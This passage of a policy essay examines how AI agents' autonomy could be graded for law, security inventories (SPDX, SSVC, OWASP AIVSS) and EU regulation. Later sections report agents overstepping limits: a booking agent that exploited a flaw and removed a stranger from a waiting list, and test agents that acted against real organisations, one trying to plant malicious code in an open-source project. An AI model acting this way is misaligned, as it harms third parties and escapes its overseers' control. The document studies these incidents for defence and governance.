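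This works well for an agent with a short list of actions, but less well for one that can write and run its own code, because code execution permits arbitrary actions, as Cihon and colleagues note, and nobody can list them all in advance. An assessor could instead grade the agent by what its accounts allow it to change. Whatever code the agent writes, it can alter the customer database without approval only if its account has permission to do so. But a mistake in those permissions would make the grade wrong, and large organisations often have many permissions to check.

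### Settings that change

A second objection is that users can make a grade out of date by changing a setting. Claude Code, for example, asks the user to approve each action by default, but a declaration based on that default would have been wrong for over 40 per cent of sessions among the most experienced users.

A law could deal with this by grading what the settings permit rather than what happens on a given day. The provider would declare the default setting and the most autonomous one available, and the deployer would declare the most autonomous setting it allows its staff to choose. If firm B's managers locked the limit at 10,000 euros, raising the lock would affect the grade, but a clerk temporarily lowering the limit to 5,000 would not. Adding a tool could also change the grade, and Feng and colleagues would require a developer to renew an agent's autonomy certificate after a change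 to its tools or environment. The deployer would need to record such changes, which is less demanding than recording everything the agent does.

If systems are graded by their maximum autonomy, a provider that offers a fully unattended mode would get the highest grade even if hardly anyone used it, and might face duties that suit only a few of its customers. Separate grades for provider and deployer reduce this problem, as long as the heavier duties apply to the deployer that turns the mode on.

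### Staying just below a threshold

If extra duties began at 10,000 euros, firm B could limit its agent's unattended payments to 9,999 euros. If the firm had previously allowed 50,000, the law would have cut the largest such payment by about 80 per cent. Lawmakers may have wanted that reduction, so setting the limit just below the threshold isn't necessarily evasion.

Evasion means lowering the grade without lowering the risk. The agent could split a 30,000-euro invoice into four payments of 7,500 euros. A firm could add a nominal approver who clicks through 400 payments an hour. On Feng and colleagues' scale, a developer could move an agent from level 5 to level 4 by letting the user, which could be another AI agent, approve some minor step. If a law graded agents by how long they work unattended, an agent could stop every 20 minutes to ask a trivial question.

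Careful drafting can close many of these gaps. Counting the daily total, or the total for each supplier, makes splitting invoices pointless. The law can require that a person with enough time and information gives the approval, although a nine-second approval is easier to detect from logs than an inattentive one. It can also require assessors to grade an arrangement by its effect, so that an approval step nobody could meaningfully use doesn't lower the grade. That last rule gives assessors more discretion and makes their verdicts less predictable. None of these proposals comes with a test of how firms respond once a grade carries legal consequences, so firms will probably find some ways to game the rules that nobody has thought of yet.

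### What a legally usable grade needs

To hold up in a dispute, a grade would need to be more like a short statement than a number. For firm B it might be: "The agent may pay suppliers up to 10,000 euros per invoice and 40,000 euros per day without a person's approval. The bank enforces both limits. The finance director last changed them on 3 March." An inspector could check each part against the bank's records. A level could then serve as shorthand for searching, as long as the law defined it by what must be approved and specified that the approver is a person, not just a "user" or an "external agent".

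The grade also has to reflect the consequences of the action. *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems. The AAM/5C Model* (2026) allows a system at its level 3 to perform acts of low or moderate criticality without continuous supervision, and reserves acts of high criticality for level 4. This distinction is sensible, but "high criticality" needs a definition too. A 10,000-euro payment could ruin a small charity but would barely affect an oil company. A law could set monetary thresholds for each sector, or let firms set their own, in which case their grades won't be comparable.

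Finally, different assessors have to give the same system the same grade. A regulator could test this cheaply before attaching any penalty to the grades, by having several assessors grade the same sample of real systems and comparing their answers, as Cihon and colleagues did. For payments, where the amounts and approvals are on record, assessors should usually agree. For an agent with broad access and the ability to run any code, they would probably agree much less often, and a regulator might do better to restrict particular actions than to rely on a grade for the whole agent.

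## What would an autonomy entry add to a cybersecurity inventory?

The case for an autonomy entry is that the same compromise does more damage when no person has to approve an agent's actions, so defenders should know which of their agents act alone. When a security team hears about a new flaw, it has to decide which systems to deal with first, and it may be enough to know that one agent pays suppliers unattended and another doesn't. An inventory can therefore use a rougher grade of autonomy than a law with fines can.

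### Deciding which agent to patch first

Suppose a company runs 40 agents that all contain a component with a newly discovered flaw. Six of them can make payments or change customer records without approval. Each patch takes two hours, and one team installs them one after another. With an ordinary SBOM, the team could find all 40 agents but would have no reason to start with those six. If it worked in random order, it would on average finish the last of the six after about 70 hours. With an accurate autonomy entry, it could finish all six in 12 hours.

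The team could also make the six agents ask for approval until it has patched them. This is faster than patching and might take a few minutes per agent, but only if the team knows which agents to change.

If the inventory wrongly listed one of the six as needing approval, the team would finish patching it only five hours later on average than in random order (after 46 hours instead of 41). The greater danger is that the team would relax after the first five, or wouldn't think to turn on approval for the sixth because the inventory showed it as already on.

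OWASP makes a similar argument in its Agentic AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS), using the example of SQL injection, a flaw that lets an attacker slip commands into a database query. OWASP considers this flaw dangerous in a passive reporting tool but catastrophic in an agent that can read the database and email the contents to a competitor by itself. However, the reporting tool presumably can't send email, so some of the extra damage comes from the agent's wider access rather than its autonomy.

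Comparing firms A and B is a fairer test because their agents have the same access. Firm A's clerk makes a false invoice less likely to succeed but can't stop the theft of passwords. An autonomy entry would therefore have helped little against the LiteLLM attack itself, though it could have helped afterwards if the thieves had used the stolen keys to send instructions to agents.

This suggests recording autonomy next to access. According to OWASP, one of the risks behind tool misuse is the lack of an authoritative inventory of agents' tools, permissions and usage policies. Firm B's 10,000-euro limit would fit under usage policies.

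### Fields that already exist

SPDX 3.0, the current generation of that SBOM format, has an optional field called autonomyType, which accepts "yes", "no" or "no assertion". The specification's summary defines the field as whether the system can make a decision or take an action without human involvement. Under the longer description, "yes" is only for fully automated systems, and "no" applies if a person is involved in any of the decisions. Neither definition reliably separates the two firms. Both would enter "no" under the longer description, because firm B's clerk still decides on the large invoices. Under the summary, firm B would enter "yes", and firm A might too, because its agent matches invoices to orders by itself.

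The draft of version 3.1 adds an isoAutomationLevel field, which uses the seven ISO/IEC levels and would distinguish the two firms. SPDX describes this classification as critical for risk assessment, regulatory compliance and user interface design. SPDX (2026) released the first candidate for version 3.1 for testing in January and warned that it might change or withdraw some features. By 12 October, SPDX's *News & Announcements* (2026) listed no final release.

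Version 3.1 may also let deployers record their settings. *What's new in SPDX 3.1* (Bennet, 2026) describes an extension for cloud services that covers deployment configuration, among other things. Bennet, who co-chairs the group responsible for the format's AI fields, plans to include security use cases for agentic AI in the second release candidate. A payment limit stored in a configuration file could then appear in an SBOM, but someone would still have to label it as a limit on autonomy.

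A third field comes from a method for prioritising software flaws called Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC). It uses a decision tree instead of a score. A security team answers a few questions about a flaw, such as whether attackers are already exploiting it, and the answers lead to a decision about how urgently to act. CERT/CC's *Autonomy*, a draft entry from the vulnerability coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University, offers three values:

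| Value | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Gated | The agent cannot act without human approval |
| Scoped | The agent can act independently, but only in tightly bounded spaces |
| Free-running | The agent can act in live systems without a human in the loop |

Firm A's agent is gated, at least for payments, and firm B's is scoped. An inventory needs plain, searchable values like these. But the definitions need some work. Firm B's agent pays real money from a live account with no human in the loop, so it also meets the literal definition of free-running. A rule that "scoped" takes precedence wherever a technical limit applies would settle this case, but assessors would then have to agree on how tight a limit must be.

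CERT/CC describes the entry as the autonomy level "of a vulnerability", which is a little odd, because the same flaw in a shared component could be rated "gated" at one firm and "scoped" at another. During an emergency, a team using SSVC would have to get the autonomy level from whoever runs each agent, or from an inventory that already listed it.

### How far autonomy moves a severity score

AIVSS turns autonomy into part of a number. Huang (2026), in *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*, dates the current version to 19 March, and the security company Spektion still gave the version as 0.8 in mid-2026. The calculation starts from the flaw's score under version 4.0 of the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), the usual scale from 0 to 10 for the severity of software flaws. It then adds an uplift for the characteristics of the agent:

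uplift = (10 − CVSS base score) × (factor sum ÷ 10) × threat multiplier

The first term is the difference between the flaw's base score and the maximum. The factor sum adds up the assessor's scores of 0, 0.5 or 1 for each of ten characteristics. One is autonomy, and the others are the agent's tools, reliance on natural language, use of context, unpredictability, opacity, memory, ability to change identity, dealings with other agents and ability to modify itself. The threat multiplier is 1.00 if attackers are already exploiting the flaw, 0.97 if working exploit code or a detailed walkthrough exists and 0.50 if the flaw is only theoretical. The assessor adds the uplift to the base score and multiplies the total by a mitigation factor, from 1.00 for weak or no mitigation to 0.67 for strong mitigation.

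An agent scores 0 for autonomy if a person always approves its actions, 0.5 if it acts alone only in non-critical or test settings, and 1 if it acts alone in production or critical systems. Firm A's agent would get 0 and firm B's would get 1.

Suppose an agent has a flaw with a base score of 7.0, the agent's other nine factors sum to 4.0, the multiplier is 0.97, and there is no mitigation. At firm A the uplift is 3.0 × 0.40 × 0.97, or 1.16, which gives a score of 8.2. At firm B it is 3.0 × 0.50 × 0.97, or 1.46, which gives 8.5. Both scores are in the "high" band, from 7.0 to 8.9. OWASP advises treating scores within a band as equivalent, so a team that followed this advice would give the two firms the same priority.

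The next table adds a second flaw and one of OWASP's own examples, in which malware feeds false data to an agent at a water treatment plant and the agent shuts off a city's supply. OWASP gives that agent an autonomy score of 1. The score for a version that needs approval uses the same formula with autonomy set to 0.

| Case | CVSS base | Other nine factors | Autonomy 0 | Autonomy 1 | Change before rounding |
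|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First flaw | 7.0 | 4.0 | 8.2 (high) | 8.5 (high) | 0.29 |
| Second flaw | 8.0 | 4.5 | 8.9 (high) | 9.1 (critical) | 0.19 |
| Water plant | 6.9 | 6.5 | 8.9 (high) | 9.2 (critical) | 0.30 |

Autonomy raises the second flaw's score less than the first's, but only the second changes band, because it was already close to the boundary. With a multiplier of 0.97, going from full approval to none adds 0.097 times the gap between the base score and 10, which is always less than one point. The increase is smallest for the worst flaws. For a base score of 9.4, which OWASP gives to a flaw that lets an attacker take over an agent and reach internal systems through it, the difference is 0.06. This is hard to avoid on a scale that stops at 10, but a defender would most like to know whether a clerk must approve what the agent sends to the bank when an attacker can take over the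 agent.

The water plant shows the mismatch most clearly. An operator who checked the reservoir and refused to approve the shutdown would have kept the city's water running, yet having that operator changes the score by only 0.3 points. But the base score already counts the loss of the water supply as a severe effect, so an assessor who expected the operator to catch the error might lower the base score too. OWASP's procedure doesn't make clear how much of the operator's value the base score should reflect.

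The mitigation factor raises the same difficulty. If an assessor also counted firm A's clerk as a strong mitigation, the first flaw's score would drop from 8.2 to 5.5 at firm A and stay at 8.5 at firm B. The gap between the firms would grow from 0.3 points to 3, although neither firm had changed.

These results follow from choices about weights, not from measurements of damage. The formula gives autonomy the same weight as memory or the use of natural language, although OWASP names autonomy as a high-impact factor for six of its ten categories of agent risk. If autonomy counted for three of the ten points and the other nine factors shared the remaining seven, the first flaw would score 7.9 at firm A and 8.8 at firm B. Before rounding, that difference is three times the original. There is no obvious way to tell which weighting is right without data on how much harm similar compromises did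 with and without human approval. OWASP acknowledges a similar lack of data for the mitigation factor, whose lower limit it calls provisional until organisations report results from real deployments.

A single autonomy field therefore seldom changes a flaw's severity band when a formula combines it with nine others. It is more useful as a filter. The team with 40 agents, for example, needed to search for those that had the flaw and could act alone.

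The score is more useful when most of it comes from the uplift. In OWASP's example, a minor flaw with a base score of 2.1 reaches 7.1 because of the agent around it. In such cases OWASP recommends restricting the agent, for instance by reducing its autonomy or its access to tools, instead of concentrating on the patch. Requiring approval for everything would lower that score to about 6.3, from high to medium. To follow this advice across a company, a security team would first need a record of how autonomous each agent is.

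### How accurate existing inventories are

Tools that generate SBOMs already get simpler facts wrong or leave them out. In *A Large Scale Empirical Analysis on the Adherence Gap* (2026), every tool tested was less than 20 per cent accurate in identifying suppliers and licences, often because the software projects had missing or inconsistent metadata. *Mind the Gap* (2026) found that tools listed substantially different dependencies for the same JavaScript and Rust projects. When a project had no lockfile (the file that records the exact versions of its dependencies), the lists differed even more or the SBOM was empty. None of the tools ever filled in the mandatory supplier field.

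Missing versions do more direct damage because they make vulnerable products harder to find. *Beyond Compliance* (2026) studied the SBOMs that GitHub generates automatically and found their version information incomplete and uneven. When a version is missing or inexact, a tool that looks for known flaws must either raise too many alarms or ignore the component. Some software is not listed at all. *Software Dark Matter* (2026) cites measurements showing that many popular software images contain manually installed programs that common SBOM generators overlook.

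An SBOM generator can look for a supplier or version in a project's files, but the clerk's approval may not be recorded there. Newer tools have the same limitation. For example, Pitloom, which appeared in SPDX's October news, creates SBOMs for Python applications and AI models by reading their build settings and model files.

In the largest study of AI inventories so far, the field autonomyType was absent from every automatically generated inventory. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (Erfan, Ryan and Rahman, 2026) covered 97,940 models with more than 100 downloads each on Hugging Face, a public site for sharing AI models. The study used an OWASP tool that builds an inventory from a model's public page and scores its completeness. The mean score was 54.31 out of 100 and the highest was 68.7.

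That zero is weaker evidence against an autonomy entry than it looks. A model has no level of autonomy until somebody builds it into an agent and decides what the agent may do alone, so its Hugging Face page is the wrong place to look for one. The tool also probably missed some information, because it found no statement of intended use for any of the models, and describing intended use is one of the main purposes of a model card. Erfan and colleagues acknowledge that the tool's extraction method may affect which fields appear.

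More worryingly, they found that almost every inventory contained a description of the model, but only 211 descriptions, or 0.22 per cent, were meaningful. The rest were placeholders. If a customer or regulator required an autonomy entry, many organisations might just write "human oversight in place". A short list of permitted values would prevent vague text, though organisations could still choose "gated" because it sounded safest.

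A deployer that fills in the entry by hand may do better, because an agent has only a few important permissions, while it can contain hundreds of software components that nobody could list reliably without a tool. The company with 40 agents could ask each agent's owner what the agent may do without approval. At 15 minutes per agent, this would take ten hours, plus any time spent on updates. That total is small compared with the 58 hours by which the entry could speed up the last of the six urgent patches. Agents that run arbitrary code would take longer to describe, and staff may be running agents that the security team doesn't know about.

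### What would get organisations to fill it in

Most obstacles to an autonomy entry are also obstacles to AI inventories in general. Friedman and Leiserson, writing for the Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank, argue that adoption needs progress on both supply (an agreed minimum specification and tools that can produce it) and demand (requests from customers and requirements in contracts and regulations). Companies may treat a specification that nobody has asked for as an academic exercise. But if customers demand inventories before anyone has agreed on the contents, suppliers have to answer a different questionnaire for each buyer and may oppose the whole idea.

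Friedman and Leiserson propose that governments and large customers first require AI suppliers to track their components internally and answer questions about them, without prescribing a format. The payment card industry already has a similar requirement for an inventory of custom software and its third-party components. Meanwhile, a working group from industry, government, research and civil society would write the specification. Their model legislation gives officials 540 days to finalise the minimum elements and another 180 to require that procurement rules include them.

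There is some sign of interest in AI inventories. Several companies sell tools that create them, and Friedman and Leiserson know of more than one major contractor that claims to compile them internally. This shows that organisations can produce them, but not that anyone has used one to respond to an attack. The inquiry into Log4j heard of no one using even an ordinary SBOM that way.

Friedman and Leiserson would judge each element by whether the supplier can readily obtain the information, whether it helps in responding to threats, and whether different organisations would record it in the same way. They don't apply these tests to autonomy. The patching example suggests that an autonomy entry would help in responding to threats. The deployer can readily obtain the information, but the provider can't. No published test shows whether different assessors would choose the same value or level,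 although the three SSVC values look easier to apply than the seven ISO/IEC levels.

An element that fails one test may still belong in the inventory. Many large AI companies treat the origin of their training data as a trade secret, but Friedman and Leiserson would still keep a field for it and state explicitly when the information is missing. They hope this would gradually push suppliers to disclose it. Similarly, marking an autonomy level as unknown at delivery could prompt the deployer to fill it in.

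A contract could give the deployer a reason to fill in the autonomy entry honestly. Friedman and Leiserson point out that a discrepancy between an inventory and the actual product can be a breach of contract on its face. If firm B's insurer required the entry and the firm wrote "gated", a single unapproved payment in the bank's records would prove the entry false.

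## What can an inventory not do, and what other cybersecurity measures can?

Firm B's security team would learn from an accurate autonomy entry that the agent can pay suppliers unattended, but the entry wouldn't check the payments or stop a bad one. An inventory has four main limits: it lists components, describes a single moment, restrains nothing, and is meant for defence against attackers. Each limit has a partial answer, though some answers rely on other cybersecurity measures.

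### Components and combinations

Firms A and B have the same list of components, but firm B could add its payment limit to its list, and that is a good enough answer for these two agents.

An inventory works less well when agents depend on each other. Suppose firm B buys a second agent that updates suppliers' bank details based on emails it receives. Its entry would show that it can edit supplier records but can't pay anyone. The invoice agent's entry would show that it can pay up to 10,000 euros, but only to accounts on file. Each entry seems tolerable on its own, but together the two agents would let anyone who can write a convincing email divert payments.

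The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners consider component-level analysis insufficient for agents because the risks often come from interactions between parts. They recommend System-Theoretic Process Analysis, a method in which analysts map who or what controls each part of a system and look for ways those controls could lead to harm. An inventory would help them draw the map. The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group gives multi-agent communication protocols as an example of what to record under system data flow. But firm B's two agents are separate products with separate SBOMs, so somebody at the firm would still have to notice the connection between them.

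### Permissions that change

An SBOM for AI has timestamps for the inventory itself, the system and each model. They show how old the information is, but not whether it is still true. The system timestamp records updates to models and other software, so a manager could raise the payment limit from 10,000 to 50,000 euros without changing that timestamp.

The Australian-led guidance describes how out-of-date permissions can cause damage. In one scenario, an agent that sorts customer support tickets receives broad access at startup. An attacker later compromises a scheduling component from another supplier. The agent keeps relying on its stored authorisation instead of rechecking each request, and the attacker reaches the agents that handle billing and refunds. The list of components can also change, because some agents create sub-agents or load new software packages while they run.

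Firm B could update its entry whenever it changed the payment limit, which might happen twice a year. That approach fails for permissions that last only minutes, such as the "just-in-time" credentials the agencies recommend for high-impact actions. These credentials expire quickly so that a thief who breaks in later finds nothing useful. An agent that gets a new credential for each payment has no standing permission to list, so the inventory would have to record the rule for issuing credentials instead.

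The agencies also recommend a central service that checks every request against current policy. If firm B had one, the service would compare each payment with the current limit, and the inventory could refer to the policy instead of copying a limit that might soon be out of date.

### Lists that can refuse access

Like CISA, the G7 agencies want organisations to connect their inventories to other security tools, such as vulnerability scanners. But ordinary scanners check for known flaws, so they wouldn't normally flag a 10,000-euro payment limit.

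Another kind of list can restrain an agent directly. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend a trusted registry of agents, in which each agent has its own cryptographic identity tied to an authorised role. An organisation using the registry regularly compares it with the agents that are actually running, and its systems deny access to any agent or key that isn't listed, so an agent that an employee had set up without telling anyone couldn't log in.

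Such a registry differs from an SBOM because the deployer keeps it, it lists whole agents, and other systems check it before granting access. If firm B's registry gave its agent the role "pay up to 10,000 euros" and the bank enforced that role, one record would both disclose and impose the limit. The limit still wouldn't block a wrong payment of 9,500 euros, which the role allows.

The agencies also advise organisations to keep a registry of third-party components, allow only approved versions of tools, and consult CISA's SBOM documents when they buy agents.

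### Harm without an attacker

In August 2026 Australia's cyber agency commented on an incident that nobody had intended as an attack. Andrew Bird, from Melbourne, wanted a place in a Pilates class that was often full. He gave the job to an agent built with OpenClaw, a tool for assigning tasks to an AI model through WhatsApp, according to A1.ro's *Un agent AI a spart sistemul unei săli de sport*, which relays a BBC report. Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026) describes how the agent found a flaw that let it book classes months further ahead than the gym allowed.

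Bird then asked whether the agent could move him up a waiting list. The agent found that the booking system didn't check who was cancelling a reservation, and it removed the person at the front of the queue. Bird moved from fourth place to third. He told the agent to undo this, but it couldn't, so he had it write a security report to warn the gym.

Australian Signals Directorate (2026) treated the case as goal misalignment, in which an agent technically achieves its objective but in a way that conflicts with what the user wanted. The evidence is fairly weak, because the agency was responding to an ABC News report from the day before and the story relies on Bird's own account of events in April. He has since deleted his blog post about it without saying why.

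If the account is right, inventories would have helped little. An SBOM for Bird's assistant would have listed OpenClaw and the model, but this could have happened without a flaw in either. An SBOM for the booking system would have listed its components, but the system could lack an ownership check even if none of those components was flawed. An autonomy entry would have shown that Bird's agent could act alone, but he already knew that because he had set it up that way. The gym and the customer who lost a place had more reason to want that information, but neither would normally see an inventory of somebody else's assistant.

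The UK government's AI Security Institute described a more serious case in *Incident Report: unsanctioned agent behaviour during cyber testing* (2026). The report covers 122 runs in which agents tried to solve a cybersecurity challenge. In ten of them, an agent took unauthorised action against real people or organisations on the internet. In the worst case, a model tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project, but a human maintainer rejected it. No one had told the model to add malicious code; it was trying to complete its task. The institute found no resulting real-world harm.

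The test conditions were unusual because the institute had deliberately allowed internet access and turned off some safeguards, and it can't say how likely such behaviour is elsewhere. It is also unsure how far the model believed it was in a fictional scenario. But the case shows that a record of autonomy may add little when the organisation running the system already knows what the record would contain. The institute knew the agents were working alone with open internet access because it had chosen to allow this. It had considered the risk acceptable for earlier models and, by its own account, didn't revisit that decision quickly enough as models became more capable.

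A reasonable reply to this fourth limit is that many defences work whether or not the intruder is human, although this favours cybersecurity in general more than inventories. A booking system that checks who owns a reservation will refuse Bird's agent just as it refuses a malicious stranger. In the British test, general security monitoring alerted the institute, which stopped all the runs within an hour. By then, though, the unauthorised activity had been going on for up to three days. The institute is now adding tighter controls on internet access and live monitoring that can block such actions.

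These defences are much weaker against mistakes an agent makes within its permissions. When firm B's agent misreads 95.00 euros as 9,500, it uses a valid login and an approved tool, and the amount is below the limit, so access controls don't block the action.

### The agencies' own advice on agents

The G7 agencies left autonomy out of their list, but some of them had already treated it as a cybersecurity matter in detailed guidance published eleven days earlier, on 1 May 2026. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* was an Australian-led publication by six agencies from the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States. Two of the six, CISA and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, also put their names to the G7 list. So did the Communications Security Establishment, which includes a third, the Canadian Centre for Cyber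 Security. No French, German, Italian or Japanese agency took part in the guidance, so it isn't a statement of the G7's position.

The agencies sort the risks of agents into five categories and give a scenario for each.

| Risk | What can go wrong | Scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Privilege | An agent has more access than it needs, or someone impersonates it | An attacker inherits a procurement agent's power to approve payments |
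| Design and configuration | The system includes unsafe components, checks permissions only once or separates its parts poorly | An attacker gets from a scheduling component to billing and refunds |
| Behaviour | An agent pursues its goal in an unintended way, deceives people or obeys a harmful instruction | An update agent deletes firewall logs because an insider asks it to |
| Structural | Errors or attacks spread through connected agents and tools | Agents accept each other's false outputs, and one of them picks a harmful tool |
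| Accountability | Nobody can establish why the system acted or who is responsible | Several agents contribute to a wrong payment, and the logs don't show which one caused it |

Autonomy doesn't have its own category because it affects all five. The agencies warn that more autonomy makes design flaws, bad settings and gaps in oversight more damaging.

The agencies' most restrictive advice is to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. But they also suggest that several agents approve actions with moderate stakes, and that a person also approve those with high stakes. Organisations that used agents only for low-risk tasks would seldom need these approvals. The agencies acknowledge that agents already operate in critical infrastructure and defence, so they presumably expect some readers to use agents for riskier tasks than they recommend.

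### Gradual deployment, approval and reversal

The agencies recommend that organisations expanding their use of agents increase access and autonomy in phases, and reduce both after failures. Firm B might start with a clerk approving everything, then let the agent pay up to 500 euros without approval, and later raise the limit to 10,000. The agencies don't say how good an agent's record should be before the next step.

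An agent that makes no errors in a supervised trial may still make them when unattended. If the agent processed 1,000 invoices without an error under the clerk's supervision, the firm could be about 95 per cent confident that the true error rate was below 0.3 per cent, by a common statistical rule of thumb (three divided by the number of trials). With 950 unattended payments a month, a rate just under that would still mean nearly three mistakes a month. The firm would also learn almost nothing from the trial about how the agent handles invoices written to deceive it, since honest suppliers don't send those. The agencies therefore also recommend "red teaming", in which testers attack the system. They caution that evaluation methods are immature and that agents may behave differently when being evaluated.

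The agencies want a person to approve actions before they happen if an error would be costly, and they want system designers or operators to decide which actions these are. An agent shouldn't make that decision. This bears directly on the gym case, where the agent apparently treated removing a stranger from the queue as part of its errand. If Bird had configured it to ask before it changed anyone else's booking, he could have refused. (Whether people who approve actions all day really catch the bad ones is a separate question.)

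An organisation should also consider how likely an error is, how much damage it could do and whether anyone could reverse it. The agencies recommend being able to return an agent to an earlier working version, which repairs the agent but doesn't undo what it has done. Firm B could restore last week's software in minutes and still be unable to recover a payment to a fraudster. Bird's agent could remove somebody from the queue but couldn't put them back. He could have discovered this by asking, before he let it cancel anything, how it would undo a cancellation.

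### Human control in other cybersecurity standards

The European standards body ETSI also includes human responsibility in its security requirements for AI. UKAuthority's *ETSI publishes principles for cyber security of AI* describes a technical specification, TS 104 223, with 13 core principles. One is to enable human responsibility for AI systems, and another is to identify, track and protect assets.

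ETSI later developed the specification into a full European standard, EN 304 223, *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025). It reinforces the earlier principles, and national standards organisations voted to approve it, according to IoT Insider. ETSI intends the standard to support the cybersecurity provisions of the EU's AI Act, particularly for high-risk systems, where it considers human oversight critical. However, responsibility does not require prior approval. Firm B's finance director can be responsible for every payment the agent makes without seeing any of them beforehand.

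On 17 June, after a public consultation, the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore completed *Securing Agentic AI* (2026), an addendum on AI agents to its general guidelines on securing AI systems. Rajah & Tann Asia's *CSA Releases Addendum on Securing Agentic AI* describes it as a response to the risks that more autonomous systems create, particularly for oversight and accountability. The measures are voluntary, as Baker McKenzie's *Singapore CSA's addendum on securing agentic AI systems* (2026) notes.

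The link to American work is less direct. ETSI has mapped its requirements to the AI Cyber Profile from NIST, the US standards institute, and to Singapore's guidelines. The mapping helps companies that have to follow several documents, but it doesn't show that NIST wants a person to approve an agent's actions. Two documents can match closely on encryption or access control and still differ on human approval.

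### Who should judge harms that aren't attacks?

Cybersecurity agencies already give advice about such harms. The Australian-led guidance explicitly covers risks from agents' own behaviour and recommends methods that deal with safety and security together. The Australian Signals Directorate published its notice on the gym case within a day of the news report.

An agency needs much less authority to give advice than to impose a duty. The G7 list and the Five Eyes guidance are both voluntary. The agencies behind them could order firm B to lower its payment limit only if national law gave them that power, because publishing guidance on agents doesn't create it.

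The guidance gives some idea of where the agencies' expertise lies. Three of its five scenarios involve a malicious person, a fourth may involve one, and only the accountability scenario is about a simple mistake. As examples of actions where an error would be serious enough to need human approval, the agencies list system resets, data leaving the network and the deletion of critical records. These are sensible choices, but they are all problems an IT department would recognise. The agencies also tell organisations to watch agents' outputs for signs of bias, but don't say how much bias would be too much.

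The United Kingdom already divides some of this work. The National Cyber Security Centre advises organisations on defending their systems, while the institute that ran the July test belongs to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, according to *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing* (Dunton, 2026). The institute is studying the incident as both a cybersecurity problem and an alignment problem (a failure of the model to act as people intended). But its main recommendation to the wider public was ordinary cyber hygiene, and it referred readers to the National Cyber Security Centre. Much of the practical defence was therefore familiar security work, even though the cause lay in the model's behaviour.

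For firm B, a security specialist could judge whether the bank enforces the payment limit, whether anyone can bypass the clerk and whether the logs are complete. An auditor or a financial regulator would be better placed than the specialist to decide whether 10,000 euros is a reasonable amount to risk on one invoice. If the agent were adjusting patients' medication, deciding how much risk is acceptable would need clinicians.

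A government could therefore ask its cyber agency to specify how organisations must enforce limits on agents, and each sector's regulator to set those limits. But each body might assume that the other has dealt with the problem. For example, the cyber agency might leave autonomy to safety law, as the G7 text allows, while the financial regulator treats an invoice agent as ordinary office software.

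## How does European Union law divide cybersecurity from autonomy?

The invoice agent falls roughly into this gap under European Union law. The Cyber Resilience Act will require its manufacturer to list its software components. The AI Act will require human oversight of AI systems in high-risk uses, which don't include paying business invoices. Neither law will require firm B to bring back a clerk's review of payments below 10,000 euros.

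### The component list under the Cyber Resilience Act

The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act covers hardware and software sold in the EU, from routers to accounting programs. Annex I requires manufacturers to identify and document each product's components, "including by drawing up a software bill of materials" in a commonly used, machine-readable format.

The SBOM must cover at least the top-level dependencies, meaning the components that the manufacturer's own code uses directly. If the invoice agent's developers had installed LiteLLM themselves, the SBOM would have to list it. If LiteLLM had been installed as a dependency of another package, the SBOM could lawfully leave it out, and an engineer searching the SBOM after the attack would not find it.

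Firms A and B may never see the SBOM anyway. Annex II requires the manufacturer to tell users where to find the SBOM only if the manufacturer has decided to share it with them. Otherwise the manufacturer keeps it on file, and a market surveillance authority (a regulator that checks products already on sale) can request it to verify compliance. A buyer who wants a copy has to negotiate for one.

The duty may not apply if the agent runs on the supplier's servers and the firms use it through a browser. The act generally excludes software offered purely as an online service, because other EU cybersecurity rules cover the companies that run it.

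The act also sets conditions for the product itself. For example, manufacturers must design products to reduce the impact of incidents, and must provide a way to record and monitor activity such as changes to data. The duty to reduce impact may not cover a payment cap, even though a cap limits what a thief can take after hijacking the agent. The act refers here to "exploitation mitigation mechanisms and techniques", which engineers usually take to mean technical barriers against hijacking. In addition, the duty falls on the manufacturer, who doesn't choose firm B's limit, so at most the manufacturer might have to offer a cap or deliver the agent with approval switched on.

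The act mostly doesn't cover harm that occurs without an attacker. Its recitals leave products' other safety risks to other product laws, with the General Product Safety Regulation as a fallback. That regulation protects the health and safety of consumers, so it wouldn't help a business whose agent misread a decimal point and overpaid a supplier.

### Autonomy in the definition of an AI system

The AI Act defines an AI system partly as one "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy". The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) repeat this phrase without giving a scale. Autonomy is a condition for counting as an AI system. Both firms' agents read invoices and match them to orders by themselves, so both are AI systems, and the clerk's involvement doesn't change that.

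The heaviest duties apply to high-risk systems. A system can be high-risk because it is a regulated product that needs an outside assessment, such as some medical devices, or a safety component of one. It can also be high-risk because its provider intends it for a use listed in Annex III of the act. These uses fall into eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. Only the listed uses count, and most AI systems in these areas aren't high-risk.

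In draft guidelines from May 2026, the European Commission calls the intended purpose "the only relevant determinant" for the listed uses and concludes that human involvement doesn't affect the classification. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the act means. But this reading fits the structure of the act, which lists uses and doesn't mention a level of autonomy at which a system becomes high-risk.

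### Why the use matters more than the clerk

Paying suppliers isn't on the list of high-risk uses, so Firm B's agent wouldn't be high-risk even if the firm raised its limit from 10,000 euros to 10 million or dismissed the clerk.

If firm A also used its agent to decide which individual customers may buy on credit, based on their personal finances, the system would be high-risk even if the clerk reviewed every decision. This is because evaluating a person's creditworthiness is a listed use. Assessing a company from its balance sheet would not make the system high-risk. Sole traders are harder to classify because the Commission counts them as natural persons but says in its draft that a system scoring the owner of an unincorporated business isn't evaluating a natural person if it uses only business data.

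Firm A might also take on the legal duties of a provider. This can happen when a deployer changes the intended purpose of a system that wasn't high-risk so that it becomes high-risk. The original supplier, which sold a tool for paying invoices, would then no longer count as the provider of that system.

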